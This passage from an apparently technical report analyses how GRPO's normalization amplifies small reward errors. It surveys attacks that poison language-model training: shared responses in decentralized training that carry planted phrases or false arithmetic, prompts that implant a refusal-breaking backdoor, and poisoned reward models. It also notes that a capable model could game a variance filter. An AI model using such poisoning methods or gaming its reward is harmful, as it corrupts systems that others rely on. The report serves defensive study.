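| Bad, without bonus | −0.167 | −0.168 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

Dividing by the standard deviation lets the bonus cancel the push against the bad response, which it would otherwise weaken by only 2%. Larger groups reduce this effect because most of them contain a good response whose reward widens the spread.

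Small bonuses are also hard to detect. A bonus of 0.01 changes the order of two responses only if their scores were within 0.01 of each other, so the reward model would still do well on a test set of clear-cut pairs. More generally, *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test that uses only the scores can reliably tell a clean system from an attacked one, because any distribution of scores could come from either. A second assessment of the same responses can help, unless the attack shifts both assessments equally.

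Even if the developer can identify the suspicious response, discounting its advantage after normalization is too late. Tian and colleagues consider a group in which every response scores 0 except one, which gets an unearned reward. In a group of eight, the other seven each get an advantage of −0.38. Cutting the eighth response's advantage by 99% doesn't change these negative advantages, so training still discourages the seven responses whose rewards were not corrupted.

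### Is GRPO robust by construction?

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* leaves GRPO out of its experiments on the grounds that the algorithm is robust to preference poisoning "by construction". That is true only when the rewards come from a fixed rule. The protection then comes from the rule rather than from GRPO, since PPO with the same rule would be equally safe from preference poisoning.

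GRPO often uses learned rewards, especially for tasks without an answer key, such as chat and image generation. Tian and colleagues trained one policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and another against a language model that judged medical answers.

One of their runs shows how badly GRPO can fail when the reward model receives corrupted input. They passed the policy's token IDs to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so it scored different text from what the policy had generated. The score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 that reference answers received, while responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. The fault was in the interface, not in poisoned preference labels, but GRPO had no built-in defence against it.

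### Poisoned responses in decentralized training

In decentralized GRPO, several computers generate responses and share them as text. Each computer then scores all the responses and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a dishonest participant can teach unwanted behaviour to the other participants' models by sharing responses that contain the correct answer along with something harmful or irrelevant.

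The corruption entered through the responses. The reward rule gave full reward for correct answers, as intended, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforced the added material along with the solution.

In the main experiments, Blagoev and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with twelve responses per prompt, a quarter of them from the attacker. They averaged the results over five seeds:

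- An arbitrary phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' responses within 40 training iterations.
- A false sum, in which 2 and 2 make 5, reached a success rate of about 90%.
- Code that imported a library chosen by the attacker reached just over 50%.
- Another attack more than doubled the length of responses.

In this report's notation, δ is zero, so a limit on score changes would have no effect. Responses with the added material earn higher clean rewards on average because they are correct more often than the rest of their group. The attack also weakens as the honest models improve, since a correct answer earns no advantage in a group where every answer is correct.

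Blagoev and colleagues used standardized GRPO throughout, so they didn't test the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick's identity gives a rough estimate. If one response in twelve is poisoned and is the only one to pass, then with the division its group has 55% as much influence as an evenly split group, and without it 31%. Dropping the division would therefore weaken an attacker who controls few of the responses, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

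A KL penalty did little to prevent the phrase attack. A 14-billion-parameter judge that set the reward of suspicious responses to zero stopped the phrase and code library attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum. The judge didn't stop the attack on length, because a long but correct solution looks much like an honest one.

### Backdoors through training prompts

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (April 2026) implanted one without altering the verifier, by adding 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request also failed to answer the problem and lost the reward.

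The corruption entered through the training prompts. As in the decentralized attacks, the verifier graded the answers correctly but did not check the rest of the response. Gupta and Joshi note that an idealized proof that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Here the verifier accepted harmful responses as long as they solved the problem.

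Guo and colleagues trained five models on mathematics, science and code, using standardized GRPO with eight responses per prompt. After training on clean data, the models complied with 11% to 26% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With the poisoned prompts added, they complied with 61% to 76%. A model counted as complying with a request if any of eight sampled responses did, so the share of harmful responses was probably lower. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed within 1.4 points of what the models achieved after training on clean data.

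The results also fit the requirement that rewards differ within a group. Guo and colleagues chose poisoned prompts on which other models' responses had earned varied rewards. Without this selection, the attack's success on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 42.6%. During training, harmful responses became more common and rewards on the poisoned prompts became less varied, as we would expect when a rewarded feature spreads through the group. But Guo and colleagues never removed the division by the standard deviation, and a lack of reward differences would have weakened the attack under mean-only GRPO too.

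Neither attack contradicts the narrow claim about preference poisoning, because neither uses preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also explicitly excludes the decentralized attack by assuming that one trusted party runs the training. The attack through prompts doesn't need an untrusted participant in the training. The attacker only has to get prompts into the training data, so a fixed reward rule alone does not make GRPO safe from poisoning in general.

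### Poisoned reward models under PPO

Research on poisoned reward models predates the wide use of GRPO. *GREAT* (2025) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. In one, Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger word that made a model comply with harmful requests. In another, Wang and colleagues made a PPO-trained model write longer responses.

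Later results suggest that these attacks are less reliable. When Guo and colleagues repeated Rando and Tramèr's approach, flipping 5% of the preference labels and training with PPO, it produced the weakest backdoor of the three training methods they compared. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* likewise reports almost no success from poisoning the reward model alone, even with 5% of the preference pairs flipped. When the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning, the attack worked on the larger models but not on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

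This is probably because the earlier poisoning made the policy comply often enough for the reward model to reinforce it. Rare compliance would also be an obstacle in GRPO. If a policy complies with a harmful request once in a thousand responses, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a complying response that could receive the bonus, whether or not advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation.

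### The missing experiment

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no experiment that poisons a reward model and then compares standardized with mean-only GRPO. The closest studies each lack part of it:

| Study | Where the corruption entered | Algorithm | Compared with and without the division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blagoev and colleagues | Shared responses | GRPO | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Training prompts | GRPO | No |
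| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning examples and preference labels | PPO and DPO, which trains directly on preferences | No |
| *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* | A bonus that the developer added | GRPO | Yes |

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* comes closest because it keeps the reward signal fixed and removes only the division. The bonus did severe damage with the division and little or none without it. But the developer chose that bonus openly and knew its exact size, whereas a poisoned reward model may apply its bonus unevenly and only when a trigger is present.

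A direct test would need one reward model trained on clean preference labels and another trained on poisoned ones. Researchers would then train the same starting policy against each, with and without the division, and measure how much more harm the poison does with the division than without it. Comparing only the two poisoned runs wouldn't be enough, because the division also changes what a policy learns from clean rewards.

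The mean-only advantages would also need rescaling to the same average size as the standardized ones, so that a fixed KL penalty doesn't make the attack look weaker in the mean-only runs.

Researchers would also have to measure the corruption within the policy's own groups. They could score the same responses with both reward models, take the differences, and subtract each group's average difference to remove any shared offset. Reward models trained on clean labels also disagree somewhat, so researchers would need several clean models to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the poison.

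Varying the size of the bonus would test the amplification most directly. That size is hard to control through poisoned labels, so some runs could add a known bonus to a clean reward model's scores. If shrinking the bonus reduced the attack's success on near-tied prompts just as quickly with division by the group's standard deviation as without it, amplification would matter less for poisoning than the algebra suggests.

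A further run should give the bonus to every response to a triggered prompt, which should have no effect under either method. The starting policy must also sometimes produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Otherwise the attack will fail in every run, and the comparison won't show the effect of the division.

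## Which changes to the normalization limit the amplification, and what do they cost?

Removing the division by the group's spread prevents tiny reward errors from being amplified, and so does dividing by a number that doesn't shrink when one group's rewards are nearly tied. Both changes slow learning wherever small reward differences are real. Filters work only under narrower conditions, and dividing by the median absolute deviation can make the amplification thousands of times worse. None of these changes does much about a verifier that passes a wrong answer.

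In the earlier group of eight equally good responses, seven scored 0.80 and one scored 0.81. The 0.81 response gets an advantage of 2.65 in standardized GRPO and 0.00875 in mean-only GRPO.

### Dropping the division

Mean-only GRPO costs nothing to compute, and it prevented the collapse of the household agents described earlier. The best theoretical case against it comes from Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They start from a standard rule of optimization, which is to take smaller steps where the gradient changes quickly. The rate of that change is the *curvature*. For right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward J is at most

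‖∇²J‖ ≤ 4X² · p(1 − p)

where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt and X is a constant that depends on how the policy represents prompts and responses. The right-hand side contains p(1 − p), the variance of the reward. A prompt with little reward variance therefore has little curvature, and a larger step on it is safe. Dividing by the spread provides that larger step.

If the gradients of different prompts don't interfere, this multiplies the convergence bound by 2.5 times the average spread, so the guarantee is better than that of mean-only training when the average spread is below 0.4. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this factor ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones. Both values are below 1, so they meet the theory's condition for a better guarantee, though this doesn't prove that training is faster.

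The argument assumes that the reward is correct. In a near-tied group where a fraction q of the policy's responses earn a stray bonus δ, the expected reward is a constant plus δq. Its gradient and curvature are both proportional to δ, so a tiny bonus produces a very flat objective. The curvature rule then gives a very large step, as does dividing by the group's standard deviation. This increases the measured reward efficiently, but here the measured reward differs between responses only because of the error.

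Ge and colleagues also compared three denominators in training, always subtracting the group mean. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and problems | Group spread | Batch-wide spread | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier grade-school problems | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 1.5B, harder grade-school problems | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
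| 7B, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

Dropping the division lowered the smaller model's score by 2 to 4 points. The differences for the larger model are within the variation between seeds. It could already solve 68% of its training problems, which left few prompts that gave it a signal, and those prompts were similar to one another. In another 7B experiment, on harder problems, dividing by the group spread scored about 6 points higher on a contest benchmark than not dividing, but with only one seed.

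Two other experiments found much larger losses in performance. *RAGEN-2* trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to cross a slippery grid called FrozenLake. Its peak success rate was 70.9% with standardized GRPO and 23.2% with Dr. GRPO, although the two methods were within a point of each other on three other tasks. Dr. GRPO also drops length normalization, so removing the division by the standard deviation may not account for the whole gap.

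The other case is the tool-use experiment in *GDPO* mentioned earlier. Format accuracy rose from 4.7% in the untrained model to 76% with the division, but fell to 0% without it. Average tool-call accuracy was only slightly lower without the division, at 29.3% compared with 30.2%.

The difference in reward scales may explain this result. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the tool-call reward ranged from −3 to 3. Suppose one response in a group of four has the right format and the tool-call scores are tied. Without the division, its advantage is 0.75. In another group, where one tool call scores 3 and the rest score −3, the best response gets 4.5. With the division, both get 1.73. The division thus gave the format reward six times as much relative weight, in the same way that it overweighted the household agents' prediction bonus. Here, though, the developers wanted the model to learn from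 the smaller reward. The difference in scales doesn't explain the fall below 4.7%, which suggests that learning the tool calls also worked against the format.

### A batch-wide spread

A compromise is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / σ_batch

In a batch with a spread of 0.5, the response scored 0.81 gets an advantage of 0.0175, and the others in its group get −0.0025. Every group is divided by the same number, so the groups have the same relative weights as in mean-only GRPO. But the overall scale changes less when the reward's units change, which makes the learning rate and the KL penalty easier to set.

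This protection depends on the scores in the rest of the batch. If every group consisted of seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81, the batch-wide standard deviation would be 0.0033, and each response scoring 0.81 would again get an advantage of 2.65.

An offset shared by all of a prompt's responses still cancels in the numerator, but it can change a batch-wide standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose a reward model adds 5 to every score on half of the prompts. A batch standard deviation of 0.5 rises to about 2.55, which shrinks every advantage by a factor of about five. A KL penalty with a fixed weight becomes about five times as strong relative to the advantages. The square root of the average within-group variance would give a batch-wide scale that these offsets don't affect.

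In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the batch-wide standard deviation to train models to reason briefly. They cut off responses at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which left many groups of 16 with only one or two correct answers. The largest advantage was 3.75 with the group standard deviation and 1.88 with the batch-wide one. The first figure is the limit for a group of 16 when using the sample standard deviation, and the second is what a single correct answer would get if the batch-wide standard deviation were 0.5.

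In the run that divided by the group spread, reward dropped sharply near step 280 and accuracy on a contest benchmark fell below 5%, while accuracy in the other run stayed above 10%. Bian and colleagues attribute the drop to the inflated advantages. Their result conflicts with that of Ge and colleagues, but neither team tested tiny reward errors, because both used right-or-wrong rewards. With such rewards, dividing by the group spread changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about 2, even in groups of 16.

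### A larger stabilizer

With a larger stabilizer ε, the denominator stays close to the group spread when the spread is large, but is nearly constant when the spread is small. The table compares the stray 0.01 with a group of eight answers in which one is right and gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

| Stabilizer ε | Advantage of the response scored 0.81 | Advantage of one right answer in eight |
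|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 2.03 |

Setting ε to 0.1 removes 97% of the stray advantage and keeps 77% of the right answer's advantage. This is probably the change with the smallest downside for a developer who wants to keep some extra weight on hard prompts.

Choosing ε is hard because it is in the same units as the reward. An ε of 0.1 has a large effect on scores between 0 and 1 but almost none on the same scores multiplied by 1,000. It also has to exceed the spread of the likely errors without exceeding the spread of real differences in quality. If a reward model's scores are always close together, there may be no value that does both.

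### Filtering groups by reward variance

Wang and colleagues discard the groups whose rewards vary least and leave the advantages unchanged. At each step they calculate the variance of the rewards in every group, rank the groups from highest to lowest variance, and keep groups from the top until these account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%.

In one example, four groups of eight responses are split evenly between right and wrong, and four other groups are nearly tied, like the test case. Each evenly split group has a reward variance of 0.286, and each near-tied group has a variance of 0.0000125. Three evenly split groups supply only 75% of the total variance, which is below the filter's threshold. The fourth brings the share above the threshold, so the filter keeps all four and discards every near-tied group.

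However, the filter compares each group's variance with the total. If rewards are nearly tied within all eight groups, each group supplies an eighth of the total variance, and the filter keeps all of them. Standardized GRPO then amplifies their errors as much as it would without the filter.

A very large error causes the opposite problem. If one response in another tied group gets a stray bonus of 10, that group has a variance of 12.5. That is more than 90% of the total, so the filter discards the four groups with correct rewards and trains only on the corrupted one.

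The training results with a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. With standardized GRPO, the filter raised peak success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but success on FrozenLake fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. With Dr. GRPO, the filter changed success on the four tasks by between −0.4 and +1.4 points. A smaller effect is expected there because mean-only advantages already give low-variance groups little weight.

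Wang and colleagues found that the filter helps when reward variance differs a lot between prompts. On FrozenLake the variance didn't differ much, so the filter threw away useful data. They also made FrozenLake more random, so that luck decided more of the reward, and the filter's benefit disappeared when 80% or more of the moves were random. High variance can come from noise as easily as from quality. They warn that a capable model could learn to make its own rewards vary to get past the filter.

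The filter needs no extra responses. In one set of runs it shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer groups reached the gradient calculation.

Ge and colleagues propose a softer version of this filter. They keep the division but sample training prompts in proportion to their reward spread. A prompt with nearly tied rewards and a spread of 0.0033 would then be sampled about 150 times less often than one with a spread of 0.5. When the prompt was sampled, its reward error would still have its full effect, but the prompt's average influence relative to other prompts would be the same as in mean-only GRPO.

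The method has to estimate each prompt's reward spread from past visits. It starts every estimate at 0.5 and moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement on each visit, so a near-tied prompt would need about 44 visits before its estimate fell a hundredfold. Late in training, the method averaged 87.1% on the 7B model's training problems, compared with 85.9% for standardized GRPO.

### Testing correctness or total reward

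DAPO has a similar filter for unanimous groups, but its published rule counts correct answers, keeping a group only if at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe this filter as the limiting case of their own, in which the kept groups supply 100% of the variance. The two rules agree only when the reward is the correctness verdict alone.

Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one earns a stray formatting bonus of 0.01. The correctness rule discards the group, but a rule that keeps any group whose total rewards differ would retain it, and the response with the bonus would get an advantage of 2.65. A developer who adds any small term to the reward should therefore filter on correctness alone. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed also saved the household agents when their training kept the division by the standard deviation.

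Filtering on correctness discards groups where every answer is wrong but some deserve partial credit, and groups where every answer is right but only some have the required format. DAPO samples more prompts to replace discarded groups, which takes more computation. A learned reward model for chat may not provide a correctness verdict to filter on. If a verifier mistakenly accepts one of eight wrong answers, the group looks mixed and passes either test.

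### The median and the median absolute deviation

Statisticians often replace the mean and standard deviation with measures that a single extreme value can't move far. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, does this for small groups. The method samples one extra response, so that the group has an odd number, and gives each response the advantage

A_i = (r_i − median) / (MAD + ε)

The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the rewards from their median. The response at the median gets an advantage of zero, so training leaves it out. An offset shared by all the rewards still cancels exactly, because it shifts the median by the same amount.

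In a near-tied group the MAD can be zero. With seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81, the median is 0.80. Seven responses are at distance 0 from it and one is at distance 0.01, so the median distance is 0. Only ε remains in the denominator. If ε is 0.000001, the response with the stray bonus gets

0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000

where the standard deviation would have given it 2.65. The other seven get exactly zero. The same thing happens in any group where more than half of the responses have the same reward, including an odd group of nine with eight equal scores. Standardization at least has a ceiling of √(G − 1), which this formula lacks.

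Correct binary rewards cause the problem too. In a group with an odd number of answers, one of the two reward values always has a majority, so the MAD is always zero. By the formula, one right answer among nine would have an advantage of a million, and the eight wrong answers would have an advantage of zero.

Kim nonetheless reports stable training and higher accuracy. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 78.9% to 83.5% in groups of two, but by only 0.1 points in groups of eight. Ordinary GRPO with the same extra response reached only 79.7% in groups of two, so the extra sampling doesn't explain the improvement. Some other part of the software, such as a larger ε or a limit on the size of the gradient, must have limited the effect of the very large advantages. Across the models tested, the extra response made training 6% to 26% slower.

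*AGPO* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried the MAD in place of the standard deviation, in a method that also adapts clipping and sampling temperature. It kept the mean as the baseline and set ε to 10⁻⁸. Its formula would give the response scored 0.81 an advantage of 875,000.

Their runs were also stable. With the MAD, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 67.5%, compared with 67.3% with the standard deviation, and the size of the gradient varied 12% less. With exact-match rewards in groups of eight, the MAD is zero in every mixed group except an even split, so applying the formula literally should have made training erratic. Their limit on the size of the gradient would keep the model's parameters from changing abruptly, but a group with an advantage of 875,000 would still outweigh every other group in its batch. The software probably handled a deviation of zero separately.

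A developer who wants to use the MAD therefore needs a lower limit on it that is large compared with likely errors. With such a limit, dividing by the MAD in near-tied groups is like dividing by a constant.

### Limiting each response's influence

The MAD does protect the differences among accurately scored responses when one score is extremely wrong. The dual-channel estimator of Li and colleagues, whose test on large outliers appeared earlier, aims to keep this protection without giving the corrupted response a huge advantage. It estimates a robust centre for the group, close to the median, and calls each reward's distance from that centre u. It then compresses the distance with

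χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

The compression leaves small distances almost unchanged and keeps large ones from exceeding κ, which is set to 1. Finally, the method divides by the root-mean-square of the compressed distances, adding 0.001 inside the root for stability.

The table shows five responses. The top one deserved a reward of 0.2 but received a stray bonus of 10. For simplicity, the last column uses the median as the robust centre.

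| Reward | Standard deviation | MAD | Dual-channel estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 2.00 | 48 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | −0.55 | −1.00 | −0.42 |

Dividing by the standard deviation almost erases the differences among the four accurate scores. Dividing by the MAD preserves them but lets the corrupted response dominate. The dual-channel estimator partly preserves the differences and limits the corrupted response's advantage. Li and colleagues prove that shifting all the rewards and dividing them by a common number cannot alone do both, so their estimator needs the compression step.

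The compression has no effect in the near-tied test case because a distance of 0.01 is far below κ, so the estimator protects only against large errors. The response scored 0.81 gets an advantage between 2.5 and 2.7, depending on where the robust centre falls.

In training with a learned reward model, the reward part of the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by only 1.0 point over GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. Two thirds of that gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved about one more problem out of 30. The other part of the method, which changes how token probabilities enter the update, contributed more. Compression can also shrink a real difference when one response is far better than the rest, so κ has to suit the scale of the reward.

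SignCert-PO gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so this test uses information about the size of reward differences that standardization removes. In the near-tied test case, lowering one score by slightly more than 0.01 would reverse the sign of the largest advantage, so the method should discount that response heavily. It would also discount real improvements that are just as small. An attacker who can plant a large bonus would still pass the test, because a small change to the reward model wouldn't reverse the sign of the resulting advantage.

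### Normalizing several rewards separately

Many developers add several rewards together before they normalize. *GDPO* instead standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then divides by the spread across the batch. This preserves distinctions that ordinary standardization loses. For example, in a group of two where one response earns neither of two rewards, the other response gets twice the advantage for earning both as it would for earning only one.

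GDPO also gives each reward full weight, whatever its original size. Suppose half of the responses in a group are right and earn 1. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones also flatter the user, which earns them an unintended 0.01. The next table compares normalizing the rewards before and after adding them together. It leaves out GDPO's batch-wide step, which only rescales the result.

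| Response | Total reward | Add, then standardize | Standardize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and flattering | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Right and plain | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong and flattering | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | −1.01 | −2 |

GDPO standardizes each reward separately, which gives flattery as much weight as correctness, so a wrong but flattering response gets the same advantage as a correct but plain one. It amplifies a tiny flattery bonus in every group where the bonus varies, whereas ordinary standardized GRPO does so only when the other rewards are nearly tied.

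GDPO allows the developer to fix this by weighting the bonus after standardization. With a weight of 0.01 on flattery, the columns of the table become almost identical. The weight also limits the bonus when responses tie on correctness. If all eight are wrong and one flatters, the flattering response's advantage before the batch-wide step is 0.0265 instead of 2.65. For a small bonus that the developer adds openly, like the prediction bonus that ruined the household agents, GDPO with explicit weights could therefore be safer than standardizing the sum. It can't help when the error is hidden inside a single reward model's score, because the error can't be separated from the rest of the score.

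Weights don't fully control what the model learns, though. *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Length was much easier to learn than correctness. With both GRPO and GDPO, a smaller model reached nearly full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

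Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%.

This condition also removes one source of near ties. If only successful responses can receive a bonus, the bonus can't create reward differences in a group where every response fails. It can still create them in a group where every response succeeds, but the policy can already do the task in that case.

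### Matching the change to the corruption

In the following table, the error is hidden in the main reward unless otherwise noted. With every method listed, a shared offset still cancels out of the differences between responses.

| Change | Tiny error in a near-tied group | One very large error | Wrong answer passed in an all-wrong group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the division | Keeps it tiny | Lets one group dominate the batch | Helps slightly | Slower learning from rare successes and small rewards |
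| Batch-wide spread | Keeps it tiny if other groups vary | Shrinks all other groups | Helps slightly | Protection depends on the batch |
| Larger ε | Keeps it small if ε is well above the error | No help | Helps slightly | Needs tuning to the reward's scale |
| Filter by reward variance | Removes it if other groups vary more | Can keep only the corrupted group | Usually no help | Discards useful data when variances are similar |
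| Filter by correctness | Removes it if all answers are right or all wrong | Same condition | No help | Discards partial credit; needs a verdict and more sampling |
| Median and MAD | Can make it far worse | Protects the other responses, not the update | Can make it far worse | Extra response in MC-GRPO; needs a lower limit on the MAD |
| Dual-channel estimator | No help | Limits it and preserves some contrast | No help | Compresses real large differences |
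| SignCert-PO | Should discount it | Little help | Little help | Discounts real small differences |
| GDPO with explicit weights | Helps only if the error is in a separate reward | Confines it to one reward | No help | Gives small rewards full weight unless the weights prevent it |
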